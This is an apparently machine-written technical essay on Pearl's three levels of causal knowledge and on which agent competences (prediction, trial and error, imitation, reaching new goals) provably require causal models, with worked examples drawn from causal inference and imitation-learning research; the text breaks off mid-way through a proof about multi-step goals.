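# How much causal knowledge different kinds of agent competence require

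## The three levels of causal knowledge and how a requirement is proved

Causal knowledge is knowledge of what produces what, rather than of what tends to occur together. People use it to plan, assign blame and explain failures, and artificial intelligence researchers have long argued about how much of it a machine needs. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the mathematics now used to study causation, has held that human-level AI is impossible without causal reasoning. But Richens and Everitt (2024) observe in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that engineers have built agents that adapt to many tasks without explicitly learning or reasoning with a causal model.

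The dispute is hard to settle in that form because "causal reasoning" covers several kinds of knowledge and "intelligence" covers several kinds of competence. A doctor who can tell from a rash which disease a patient has may not know what a drug would do to the disease. A doctor who knows what the drug does may still not know whether a particular patient who died would have survived if they had taken it.

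### Pearl's three levels

Pearl separates these kinds of knowledge in a short note, *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy*, and uses the same scheme in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018). Other writers call the levels "rungs" or "layers".

| Level | Name | Typical question | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Association | What does seeing X suggest about Y? | What does a symptom reveal about the disease? |
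| 2 | Intervention | What happens to Y if I do X? | If I take aspirin, will my headache go? |
| 3 | Counterfactual | What would Y have been, had X been different? | Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache? |

Level 1 questions are about ordinary conditional probabilities, P(y | x). Level 2 questions are about P(y | do(x)), where do(X = x) means setting X to x from outside rather than observing that X is x. A typical level 3 quantity is the probability that Y would have been y had X been x, given that X was in fact x′ and Y was y′. Anyone who can answer level 3 questions can also answer those at levels 1 and 2, since "what will happen if we double the price?" amounts to asking what would happen had the price been twice its current value.

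Shop pricing illustrates the gap between the first two levels. In a Wall Street Journal article on the hierarchy, a new manager studies past sales, raises the price of toothpaste and loses customers. The previous manager had changed prices only when competitors did, so the sales records did not show how customers would respond if only this shop raised its price.

### Structural causal models and the do-operator

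A structural causal model determines the answers at all three levels. It has a set of variables of interest, one equation for each variable, and a set of random background inputs with a probability distribution. Each equation computes its variable from some of the other variables and some of the background inputs, and no variable depends on itself, even indirectly. The background inputs are the only source of randomness, so once they have their values, the equations determine all the variables.

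*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) works through a medical example. A quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. Of the resistant patients, 95% have hypertension, and none of the others do. Doctors give a drug to 90% of patients with hypertension and to 10% of those without. All resistant patients who take the drug survive, and all other patients who take it die. Without it, 70% of resistant patients and 30% of the others survive.

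At level 1, the drug looks excellent, since 74% of those who took it survived, against 32% of those who did not. For level 2, we replace the equation for the doctors' choice with a constant, keep the other equations, and solve again. Survival is then lower with the drug, at 25% if everybody gets it and 40% if nobody does. The drug looks good at level 1 because doctors gave it mostly to the patients it suits.

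An example of a level 3 question is how many of the patients who went untreated and died would have lived on the drug. To answer it, we keep only the background inputs that produce "untreated and died", which have a total probability of 0.483, switch the treatment to "yes" and solve the equations again. Inputs with a probability of 0.0105 now lead to survival, so the answer is 0.0105/0.483, or about 2%. By the same method, about 89% of the untreated patients who survived would have died on the drug. So the doctors chose well, although treating everyone would be disastrous.

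### Causal Bayesian networks

People seldom know a system's equations. A causal Bayesian network is a coarser object that does without them. It consists of a directed graph, in which arrows run into each variable from its direct causes (its parents), and a table for each variable with its probabilities given its parents. Multiplying the tables gives the joint distribution of all the variables, which is level 1:

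P(v₁, …, vₙ) = ∏ᵢ P(vᵢ | paᵢ)

Here paᵢ stands for the values of the parents of variable i. Any Bayesian network has this property. A causal one also has to yield the right result for every intervention by the truncated factorisation formula:

P(v₁, …, vₙ | do(x)) = ∏ P(vᵢ | paᵢ), with the product running only over variables outside X

The formula holds for values that agree with x, and all others get probability zero. It removes the table for each variable that someone has set and leaves the other tables unchanged. In the medical case, do(drug = yes) removes the table for the doctors' choice. Survival then has probability 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.25, as before.

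The graph has to include every common cause of the variables in it. An unobserved common cause of an action and its outcome is a confounder, and it can make level 2 questions unanswerable even for someone who knows the arrows and has unlimited data. Bareinboim and colleagues construct two models with the same graph, the same confounder and the same joint distribution, but P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) is 5/8 in one and 1/4 in the other.

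A causal Bayesian network determines the answers to questions at levels 1 and 2 only. For example, a table that gives treated patients a 50% chance of recovery does not specify which of them would have recovered without treatment.

### Why a lower level leaves a higher one open

An example with two yes-or-no variables shows that level 1 does not determine level 2. Let P(X=1) = 0.5, P(Y=1 | X=1) = 0.8 and P(Y=1 | X=0) = 0.2. Then X and Y are both 1 in 40% of cases and both 0 in another 40%, and each of the two mixed combinations occurs in 10%. Because this distribution is symmetric in X and Y, it fits a network in which X causes Y, with the probabilities above, and equally well a network in which Y causes X, with P(Y=1) = 0.5, P(X=1 | Y=1) = 0.8 and P(X=1 | Y=0) = 0.2.

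Setting X to 1 means removing the table for X. If X causes Y, the table for Y given X still applies, so P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) is 0.8. If Y causes X, the distribution of Y doesn't change, so P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) is 0.5. Someone who only observes X and Y can't tell which figure is right, however much data they collect.

Two models that use a fair coin U, with values 0 and 1, show the same for levels 2 and 3. Model A has the equation Y = U. Model B has the equation Y = X xor U, where "xor" yields 1 when exactly one of its inputs is 1.

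| Coin U | A: Y if X=0 | A: Y if X=1 | B: Y if X=0 | B: Y if X=1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each row has probability one half, so P(Y=1 | do(x)) = 0.5 in both models, for either value of x. If someone has seen a case with X=0 and Y=0, the coin must have come up 0 in both models. Had X been 1, Y would still have been 0 in model A but would have been 1 in model B.

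If X is a treatment and Y is recovery, the treatment does nothing in A, while in B it cures half the population and prevents the recovery of the other half. A randomised trial would find a 50% recovery rate in both arms whether A or B was true, and it couldn't distinguish them because no patient is observed both with and without the treatment.

Experiments do narrow the possible range for the share of people who would recover with treatment but not without it. Given the trial's results, that share must lie between 0 and 0.5, and A and B are the two extremes. If the trial had found recovery rates of 80% with treatment and 20% without, the share would have to lie between 0.6 and 0.8.

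Bareinboim and colleagues proved that such gaps are the normal case. Level 3 "collapses" to level 2 in a structural causal model if every other model that matches it on all level 2 answers also matches it on all level 3 answers. Collapse of level 2 to level 1 is defined the same way. The causal hierarchy theorem they proved is that for almost all structural causal models, neither collapse occurs. "Almost all" means that the exceptions have measure zero. Such exceptions exist, but a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over models has probability zero of being one.

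The exceptions all concern the step from level 2 to level 3. Level 2 never collapses to level 1, because for any model one can build another with the same joint distribution but different effects, for instance by letting a single hidden variable drive everything. Level 3 can collapse to level 2 when the mechanism is deterministic. If X copies a fair coin and Y copies X, experiments show that Y always equals the value X is set to, which determines what Y would have been in every case. It is debatable how reassuring "measure zero" is, since nobody draws the world's mechanisms at random and engineers build deterministic ones on purpose.

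Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, reach a similar result using topology instead of measure theory. They show that the models in which level 3 collapses to level 2 form a "meager" set, meaning one that is small in a topological sense. It follows that no assumption strong enough to justify arbitrary level 3 conclusions from level 2 data could be verified statistically, even by someone who could run every conceivable experiment.

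With the right assumptions, lower-level data can still answer higher-level questions. Someone who knows the graph, and knows that it leaves out no confounder, can use the truncated factorisation formula to get every level 2 answer from level 1 data. If there are no confounders, the equations are linear and the noise is not Gaussian, passive data can identify the whole model.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin has objected that the distinction between levels 2 and 3 is unjustified because the definition of an intervention already involves a counterfactual. *Multiteam semantics for interventionist counterfactuals* (2023), which reports the objection, also notes that knowing which variables affect which can be enough for level 2, while level 3 typically requires the exact form of the causal laws. The two coin models differ in the exact form of their laws, whatever the levels are called.

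### From questions to abilities

Pearl's note classifies causal information by the questions it can answer. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) apply the hierarchy to learning agents in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*. They also describe it as a classification of concepts, and so of the questions that agents can represent. The Wall Street Journal's article instead treated the levels as a ranking of minds, placing current machines and many animals, including Pavlov's dogs, at the level of association. Moving from the classification to a claim about what an agent must know to do well requires a further argument.

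Richens and Everitt explain why the causal hierarchy theorem does not prove that an agent needs causal knowledge. The theorem shows that level 1 data do not suffice to answer all level 2 questions. The only claim of necessity that follows is the trivial one that an agent needs level 2 knowledge to answer them all. But an agent seldom wants all the answers. It wants a good action, and the same action may be good in very different worlds. An agent also doesn't have to learn from passive data alone, since it can get level 2 information by acting and observing what happens.

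In the 0.8 and 0.5 example, suppose an agent can set X at no cost and earns 1 when Y is 1. If X causes Y, setting X to 1 earns 0.8 on average and setting it to 0 earns 0.2. If Y causes X, the agent earns 0.5 on average whatever it does. Setting X to 1 is therefore a best choice in both worlds, and the agent can follow that rule without knowing which world it is in. Now suppose setting X to 1 costs 0.1. It is still the better choice in the first world, by 0.7 to 0.2, but it is the worse one in the second, by 0.4 to 0.5. With this cost, the agent needs level 2 knowledge to make the best choice in both worlds.

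### Policies, regret and two kinds of change

A policy is the rule by which an agent turns what it observes, and its goal, into an action. Its regret is how far it falls short of the best possible policy for the same task. Richens and Everitt measure it as a difference in expected utility:

δ = (expected utility of the best policy) − (expected utility of the agent's policy)

In the world where Y causes X, an agent that gives up 0.1 to set X to 1 has a regret of 0.1. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) uses a relative version of regret for goals that an agent either achieves or misses. An agent with failure rate δ achieves each goal with a probability of at least (1 − δ) times the highest attainable probability. Both definitions refer only to results, so they apply equally to a neural network, a lookup table and a person. They also cover agents that are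 good but not perfect.

An agent's competence can extend beyond one fixed task through task transfer or across domain shifts. In task transfer, the agent has to reach new goals while the environment stays the same. In a domain shift, the goal stays the same but the way the environment produces its variables changes, which one can model as an intervention. Richens and Everitt's examples of such interventions include moving the objects in an image and adding noise to a variable. Some changes are poorly described as interventions, such as the arrival of new variables or a bias in which cases the agent sees.

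The same joint distribution shows why an agent may need causal knowledge to handle a domain shift. An agent sees X and has to guess Y. Guessing that Y equals X is right 80% of the time, whichever variable is the cause, so level 1 knowledge is enough. Then someone tells the agent that X will be inverted from now on, 1 for 0 and 0 for 1. If X causes Y, then Y responds to the inverted value, and the old rule is still right 80% of the time. If Y causes X, the inversion happens after Y has taken its value, so the old rule is right only 20% of the time and the opposite rule 80%. An agent that keeps using the old rule then has a regret of 0.6. An agent that knows only the old joint distribution can't tell which rule to use, even after the announcement, because the answer depends on whether X causes Y or Y causes X.

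### Sufficiency and necessity

A proof of sufficiency derives a policy from a model. Given the true causal Bayesian network, the payoffs and a description of the change, one can compute the expected utility of each action and choose the action with the highest. Richens and Everitt add that small errors in the network's probability tables lead to proportionally small regret. The proof establishes one way to be competent, but a competent agent might use another.

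A proof of necessity gives a procedure for computing the model, or part of it, from an agent's behaviour. The procedure can assume only that the agent has low regret over some range of tasks, and it must work for every such agent, whatever its internal workings. If it does, no agent can be competent over that range unless its policy carries that information. If the policy can also be computed from the model, and the whole model from the policy, the two are informationally equivalent.

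The choice above is a simple example. Suppose an observer varies the penalty c for setting X to 1, leaves setting X to 0 without a penalty, and records what the agent does at each value of c. A perfect agent sets X to 1 whenever c is below the effect of X on the probability that Y is 1. That effect is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 if X causes Y, and zero if Y causes X. The value of c at which the agent switches therefore equals the effect. An agent whose regret never exceeds δ may switch too early or too late, but by at most δ, so the observer's estimate of the effect is off by at most δ.

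How much we can infer from an agent's choices depends heavily on the range of tasks. If the only cost tested is 0.7, a good agent declines in both worlds, so we can't infer anything about the arrow from its choice. No schedule of costs would distinguish the two coin models, because setting X does not change the chance that Y is 1 in either of them. To refute a claim of necessity, it is therefore enough to produce one policy that has low regret in two environments with different models, as "set X to 1" did when setting X was free.

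Transportability theory, a branch of causal inference, specifies which causal knowledge allows conclusions to carry over from one environment to another when all of the reasoner's assumptions are expressed as a causal graph. Richens and Everitt point out that concluding from this that agents need causal knowledge would beg the question. A learning system may exploit other regularities, which may be good enough for many practical tasks.

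Researchers have since proved full-scale theorems that recover a model from a policy. What such a recovery establishes about the agent is a separate matter: Richens and colleagues caution that their own proof shows that a policy encodes a model, and does not show that the agent uses it, for planning or anything else. They also suggest that there may be an "agential version" of Pearl's hierarchy, in which different capabilities provably require different degrees of causal knowledge. Four competences are candidates for a place in it:

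- performing well in the environment where the agent trained, at the task it trained on
- reaching new goals in that environment
- staying competent when the environment changes
- planning with counterfactuals, where the choice of an action turns on what would have happened otherwise

These may not line up neatly with the three levels. The last one seems most likely to need level 3, and *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) finds that the models that can be recovered from capable agents don't reach that level without further assumptions.

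## Performing well in an unchanged environment

### Prediction

An agent that only has to predict, on data like the data it learned from, needs no more than level 1 knowledge. Suppose it sees X, guesses Y, and pays a loss ℓ that depends on its guess f(x) and the true value y. Its expected loss is

Σₓ P(x) Σᵧ P(y | x) ℓ(f(x), y)

We can choose f(x) separately for each x, so the best guess depends only on P(y | x). If the loss counts wrong guesses, the best guess is the most probable value of Y given x, so for a yes-or-no guess we only need to know whether P(Y=1 | x) is above or below one half. If the loss is squared error, the best guess is the average of Y among cases with that x. Two environments with the same joint distribution therefore have the same best predictor, whichever way their causal arrows point.

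A predictor can also rely on things that don't cause what it predicts. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) points out that this does no harm while the training and test distributions are identical, because the correlations still hold. Likewise, *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) says that predicting each item in a sequence by conditioning on all the earlier ones is optimal in expectation, even when hidden variables govern the sequence.

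All of this assumes that P(y | x) is the same in use as in training. An agent that acts can break that assumption even if nobody else changes the environment, because its actions influence what it sees next.

### Acting by trial and error

An action's payoff is the expected reward given do(a), which is a level 2 quantity. In their introduction to causal reinforcement learning, Bareinboim and colleagues place ordinary supervised learning at level 1 and questions such as "what if I brake hard?" at level 2. But an agent that can try its actions doesn't need a causal model to answer such questions. If it picks an action by tossing a coin, no hidden cause can influence both the choice and the outcome. P(y | a) in the agent's own log therefore equals P(y | do(a)), so the agent can estimate an action's effect by averaging the rewards that followed it.

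The standard example is a two-armed bandit, a slot machine with two levers. Suppose the first lever pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the second with probability 0.5. After 100 pulls of each, there is about a 0.2% chance that the second lever has paid at least as often as the first. The agent still knows each win rate only to within about ten percentage points, but it just needs to know which is higher. Always pulling the first lever has zero regret on this machine, and also on machines where the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, or 0.02 and 0.01.

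So a perfect policy for the bandit encodes one inequality. The inequality is level 2 knowledge because it is about the effects of actions, but it is a very small part of level 2. It includes no probabilities and nothing about how the machine works.

Even trial and error can leave an agent with a false belief if it stops experimenting too soon. Suppose the agent is right about the second lever but thinks the first pays only 40% of the time. It always pulls the second lever, wins half the time as it expected, and never discovers that it is losing 0.2 per pull. *Unintended Consequences* (2026), a formal model of how agents revise their causal beliefs, contains a general version of this, in which an agent can keep a wrong causal model permanently if the evidence from its own actions fits the model.

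### What one-step goals reveal

Richens and colleagues proved that if an agent is optimal for every one-step goal, its policy gives no non-trivial bound on any transition probability. A one-step goal is a set of states, and the agent achieves it if the next state is in that set. A transition probability is the probability of a particular next state given the present state and the action taken. The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions.

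The proof goes as follows:

1. In state s, the chance that action a achieves the goal G is P(next state in G | s, a). An optimal agent picks an action for which this is highest.
2. A list of the best action for each state and each goal is therefore enough to write down the whole policy.
3. Now take a kernel in which all actions have the same effects. Every action is then a best action for every goal, so this kernel fits any list.
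4. The probabilities in such a kernel can have any value between 0 and 1. The list therefore can't exclude any value for a given transition, and neither can the policy.

The conclusion also holds without the ties in step 3, so it doesn't depend on the arguably odd test of an environment where actions make no difference. A new kernel can follow the true one 1% of the time and an action-independent one the other 99%. All the differences between actions then shrink by the same factor, so the best actions stay the same, while the probabilities can change to almost any value. For example, if two actions reach a state with probabilities 0.7 and 0.5, the new kernel can have 0.007 and 0.005, or 0.997 and 0.995.

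The policy still reveals a top-ranked action for each goal, with ties allowed, and this limits which probabilities can occur together. If the agent picks a over b to reach a state, then a is at least as likely as b to reach it, so the probabilities cannot be 0.1 for a and 0.9 for b, although each value is possible on its own. If the agent picks a both to reach the state and to avoid it, the two probabilities must be equal. The policy gives a complete ranking for each goal when there are two actions, but only a top-ranked action when there are more. Richens and colleagues write that no procedure can even partially determine the transition probabilities from such a policy, which is true of each probability on its own but too strong for the kernel as a whole.

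An observer who could vary the penalty for setting X to 1 was able to measure the size of an effect, because the agent switched when the penalty equalled the effect. One-step goals contain nothing like a penalty. The agent compares the chances of one outcome under different actions, and never compares a chance with a known amount. (Goals with several steps do allow such comparisons, and Richens and colleagues' main theorem uses them to recover the kernel.)

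The theorem assumes a perfect agent, but dropping that assumption wouldn't make the kernel easier to recover, because a procedure that worked for every agent with low regret would also have to work for perfect agents. An agent with a single fixed goal reveals even less, since it shows only one best action per state.

### Learning from other agents' records

An agent often can't experiment freely and has to learn from records of what others did. If it then chooses differently from them, its choice is an intervention. The recorded agents had reasons for their actions, and those reasons may also have affected the outcomes.

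Suppose a hospital has these records of a drug:

| Condition | Share of patients | Share treated | Recovery if treated | Recovery if untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 50% | 20% | 90% | 80% |
| Severe | 50% | 80% | 50% | 30% |

The drug helps both groups. But 80% of the treated patients are severe cases, so the recovery rate among the treated is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 58%. Among the untreated, who are mostly mild cases, it is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 70%. These figures correctly predict how these doctors' patients will fare. But a learner that used them to choose one treatment for everyone would give nobody the drug.

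The back-door adjustment corrects this by weighting each group by its share of all patients instead of its share of the treated or the untreated:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)

Here z is severity. With the drug, recovery is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 70%. Without it, recovery is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 55%. The doctors achieved 64%, so the learner that ignores severity does worse than the doctors it learned from, while the one that adjusts for it does better.

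The formula is valid only if severity affects the doctors' choice and not the other way round. If the "severe" label were instead a blood reading taken after treatment, and the drug often caused the bad reading, the records could be identical. But with no other common cause, the true effects would be the unadjusted 58% and 70%, and adjusting would lead the learner to recommend a harmful drug. The learner therefore has to know the direction of the arrow between treatment and the label, which these records don't contain.

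If the records omit severity, no calculation can determine the drug's effect from them. They show only that half the patients got the drug, that 58% of those recovered, and that 70% of the others did. These figures fit both the world in the table, where the drug raises recovery by 15 percentage points, and a world with no confounder, where it lowers recovery by 12. A learner that hedges by treating a random five-ninths of patients has a regret of about 0.067 in both worlds, and no policy based on these records has a lower worst-case regret. For this learner, low regret in both worlds requires level 2 knowledge, even though the environment never changes.

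A learner that can see each patient's severity when it acts has an easier task. It can compare treated and untreated patients within each severity group and choose to treat both groups, without any adjustment. In general, a learner runs into trouble when it acts on less information than the recorded agents used.

The adjustment also needs some variation in the records. If the doctors had treated every severe case and no mild one, nobody could tell how mild cases respond to the drug. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (Ghosh, 2026) studied how much such variation matters in tasks where several agents with hidden intentions have to coordinate. Ghosh replaced a proportion of the experts' recorded actions with random ones and trained models of the environment on the results. Across 1,240 models, those with a more accurate causal graph also predicted better.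 But the correlation disappeared among models trained with the same proportion of random actions, and a model without a graph did equally well on the same data. The graph helped when agents saw only part of the state, and when the layout went beyond the training examples.

### Copying an expert

An agent can avoid estimating effects by doing what the recorded agents did. If a learner sees each patient's severity and treats 20% of mild and 80% of severe cases, as the doctors did, it will match the doctors' 64% without knowing whether the drug works. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) proves more generally that copying the expert's action probabilities reproduces the expert's performance if the learner sees all the direct causes of the expert's action and no hidden common cause affects that action.

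This assumes that the learner copies those probabilities exactly. De Haan and colleagues showed that a learner that doesn't can perform badly. They studied behavioural cloning, in which a network learns to predict an expert's action from what the expert saw. Their main example is a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network shown the dashboard can predict braking very well from the light, because a driver who is braking now will usually still be braking a moment later. But when the network drives, it brakes only if the light is already on. If the dashboard is hidden, the network has to base its braking on pedestrians instead, and it drives well.

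To test this, de Haan and colleagues trained networks with and without the expert's previous action as an extra input, in two control tasks, MountainCar and Hopper, and in three Atari games. All the networks predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on held-out demonstrations. But when the networks had to perform the tasks themselves, those with the extra input needed many more demonstrations to match the others, or failed completely. In Pong, the network with the extra input played worse even though it predicted the expert's actions more accurately.

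They also cite an earlier driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in a realistic video game, which compared networks with and without information about the car's past positions:

| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out demonstrations (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Human interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

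The environment's mechanisms did not change in any of these tests. The situations changed because the network was choosing the actions instead of the expert. Exact level 1 knowledge would have been enough in principle, because the previous action adds nothing to the prediction once we know what the expert responds to. But demonstrations contain few cases in which the brake light is on without a pedestrian or off with one, so a network can fit the demonstrations closely while relying on the brake light instead of the pedestrian.

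De Haan and colleagues address this problem by getting level 2 information. They train one network to represent many policies, each using a different subset of the inputs, then try the policies and keep the subset that earns the most reward. In MountainCar and Hopper, this took tens of episodes and found the inputs the expert used. The learner can also ask the expert what to do in selected situations. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) corrects imitators that repeat the previous action, using only recorded demonstrations.

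The problem persists in recent systems. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a real robot that has to pull a book from a shelf horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book lies on top. In the demonstrations, each motion occurred mostly with one background colour. The robot reached 84% success with a method that traces failures to particular demonstrations so that engineers can rebalance the data.

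Learning by trial and error doesn't automatically prevent such mistakes either. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used rewards to train language models that can search the web or run Python code. The training set had 500 factual questions, for which search is useful, and 500 maths problems. In one run, every factual question carried a label that looked like a web index entry. Adding the label to school maths problems then raised the share of needless searches from 0.9% to 40.1%. Accuracy hardly changed, at 83.0% with the label and 84.4% without it.

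During training the label appeared only where search was useful, so relying on it did not hurt the agent's performance. The effect also appeared only for a skill the agent had learned. Its maths barely improved in training, and the labels that suggested Python on maths problems later changed its use of Python on similar factual questions by less than one point in two of three cases. Needless searches disappeared when Yang and colleagues deducted 0.5 from the reward for each tool call that another language model judged unnecessary.

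### When the expert sees more

Copying can fail even with perfect prediction if the expert sees something that the learner can't. Zhang and colleagues give the example of drones that film cars from above. The driver reacts to the tail light of the car in front, which the drone can't see. In a simplified version, all variables are 0 or 1, Z is what the drone sees of the traffic, and L is the tail light:

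- L = Z xor U, where U is a fair coin
- the driver's action is X = Z xor (not L)
- the reward is Y = X xor Z xor L

The driver always earns 1, but given Z alone, the driver's action looks like a coin toss. A learner that reproduces this behavior perfectly also chooses at random, so it earns 0.5 on average. No other policy that depends only on Z would earn more.

Zhang and colleagues prove that copying works if and only if the learner can see a set of variables that blocks every connection between action and reward that remains in the causal graph after the arrows leaving the action are deleted. The learner should then copy the expert's action probabilities given that set. In the tail-light example no such set exists, because the light influences both the action and the reward. If the light affected only the driver's action, copying based on Z would succeed.

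The criterion can also require a learner to ignore information. In a second highway test, the learner could also see the brakes of a car on the left. That car's braking depended on the same tail light and on hidden weather that affected the reward. Zhang and colleagues found that the distance between the learner's reward distribution and the expert's was 0.0018 for a learner that ignored the left-hand car and 0.2937 for one that used it.

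"If and only if" here covers only what the graph alone can guarantee. When the criterion fails, a learner can sometimes still use the actual probabilities in the records to match the expert. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a hidden cause affects both action and reward, but always choosing X = 0 happens to earn the same average reward as the expert, 0.82.

Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim (2022), in *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, extend the criterion to sequences of decisions, where it is again necessary and sufficient. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) distinguishes hidden causes the expert can see, such as the tail light, from those the expert can't see either.

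*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) extends these methods to long tasks. In one, a four-legged robot walks through a maze in a hidden wind. The expert knows which way the robot faces, while the learner has only a compass that the wind disturbs. The compass reading correlates with the expert's turns in the demonstrations but affects nothing. Learners that used it almost never reached the goal. Two new methods that leave such variables out averaged about 90% of the expert's success rate across the tasks.

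Even with the right variables, plain cloning reached only 88.9% of the expert's success in a medium maze, 71.2% in a large one and 30.8% with a humanoid robot, because small errors accumulate over a long walk. Tagor and colleagues assume that the causal graph is known, so their results show that this knowledge is useful, but not that an agent must have it. The wind also changes between the demonstrations and the test, so a domain shift explains part of the other methods' failure.

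### Mistaking one's own actions for evidence

Ortega and colleagues describe another way in which a good predictor can become a bad agent. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other contains a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. In a model of the expert's behaviour, the expert opens each box with probability one half, and opening either one always leads to the prize.

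Now let a learner that doesn't know where the prize is act on this model. It picks a box at random. If it then conditions on its choice, as it would on the expert's, it concludes that the prize must be in that box. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. The learner should treat its own choice as an intervention and apply the back-door adjustment over the location θ of the prize:

P(prize | do(a)) = Σ_θ P(prize | θ, a) P(θ) = 1 × ½ + 0 × ½ = ½

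Another experiment used a bandit with five levers. The best lever paid with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. The expert was given the identity of the best lever and pulled it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10% of the time. The learner wasn't given this information and imitated the expert for 20 rounds. When it conditioned on its own actions, it settled on the best lever in only one of three runs. When it treated them as interventions, it pulled the best lever in 14 of the 15 final rounds (five from each run).

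The first learner got stuck because it mistook its own pulls for an expert's. An expert is six times as likely to pull a given lever if it is the best one, so each pull multiplied the learner's odds that the lever was best by 6. A loss then divided those odds by 3, leaving them twice as high as before the pull. A learner that treats its pulls as interventions updates only on the winnings, tripling the odds after a win and cutting them to a third after a loss.

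Language models can have the same problem, since a chatbot generates part of the text it then conditions on. Ortega and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined fast-food chatbot that keeps returning to cheeseburgers after a customer corrects it. The problem disappears if no hidden variable influences both the expert's actions and the outcomes, and it is small if the learner can soon infer that variable from its observations. Otherwise, a learner can train with an expert who watches it act and says at each step what they would have done. Ortega and colleagues say that recorded demonstrations alone are not enough in general unless the learner makes assumptions about the hidden variable.

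*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes these delusions and causal confusion in a single framework. In the driving example, the hazard on the road is the hidden confounder because it makes the expert brake, which turns on the brake light.

### Learning to experiment from records

Pearl has argued that a system that only optimises some property of observed data stays at level 1, whatever the property is. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) shows that such a system can still learn how to get level 2 knowledge by intervening after training.

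The simplest environment in the study has five variables, A to E, with new causal links in every episode. An expert first sets each variable in turn and watches what happens. It then receives a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and chooses the best intervention. The learner is trained only to predict the expert's actions. In the training episodes, D never influenced E, directly or indirectly, although the two could be correlated. In the test episodes, D was the strongest influence on E.

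The learner still earned close to the maximum reward. Its choices matched the optimal ones better than they matched any of four simpler rules, two of which used only correlations. It could not succeed at test time without experimenting. In a version with ten variables, five of which mattered in each episode, it learned to experiment on just those five, even when it had never seen that combination.

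Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text. In a text-based task, the model had to find out by experiment whether colour, shape or texture determined which object earned a reward. Its prompt contained four worked examples in which the answer was always one of two features, followed by a case in which the answer was the third. The model succeeded only when the examples included explanations or reasoning.

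These results are compatible with Ortega and colleagues' warning. In their example with the boxes, the expert privately knew where the prize was. Lampinen and colleagues' expert learns everything from experiments in the record, so no hidden variable connects its actions to the outcomes, and copying it is safe. The learner is passive, but its data are full of interventions and their results, as is much of the text that language models learn from, such as scientific papers and accounts of debugging.

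In training, the learner acquires a procedure for finding out the effects of actions, but it has to find out the effects themselves anew in each episode. The environments were also simple, with small acyclic graphs and few possible experiments. Lampinen and colleagues expect that agents that also train on their own actions will generally learn more robust strategies.

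## Reaching new goals in the same environment

An agent can be perfect at every one-step goal without knowing a single transition probability, because it only has to rank its actions. But a multi-step goal can require the agent to repeat an action many times and succeed a certain number of times, and an agent needs some idea of how often the action succeeds to choose well between two such goals. Richens and colleagues used this fact to prove that if an agent handles enough multi-step goals well, an observer can use its policy to compute the transition kernel, which is the full list of the environment's transition probabilities.

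The theorem bears on an old dispute about whether an agent needs a model of its environment. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that an agent could behave intelligently by reacting to what it perceives. Many engineers have followed him by building "model-free" agents, which don't explicitly learn to predict their environment. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's "good regulator theorem" of 1970, by contrast, supposedly established that every good controller of a system must be a model of it. Richens and colleagues object that it only establishes, under strong assumptions, that the controller's policy is deterministic, so a policy that takes the same action in every state would count as a model. Their own stricter standard requires a model to predict what each action will do.

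### The setting

As in the theorem about one-step goals, the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions. The agent always sees the current state and can reach any state from any other, and the transition probabilities stay the same over time.

The simplest goals are to reach a certain state or take a certain action now, at the next step or eventually. A sequence consists of several of these simple goals, called sub-goals, in a fixed order. An either-or goal lets the agent choose which of several sequences to complete. For example, a maintenance robot's goal may be either to repair a machine step by step or to find an engineer and report the fault. The goal depth n is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence.

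The agent receives a goal and chooses each action deterministically from that goal and the history so far. Its failure rate δ is an upper bound on its relative regret, as defined earlier, for every goal of depth n or less. For example, if the best possible robot would succeed half the time, a robot with δ = 0.04 succeeds at least 48% of the time. The theorem assumes nothing about the agent's architecture or training.

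Anyone who has the kernel can plan the best policy for any goal, so what needed proof was necessity.

### How choices reveal a probability

Suppose a robot can push a sticky door, which opens with probability P. To find P from the robot's policy, an observer picks a number of tries N and a number k, and sets an either-or goal:

- begin by turning left, then push the door N times and have it open at most k times
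- begin by turning right, then push the door N times and have it open more than k times

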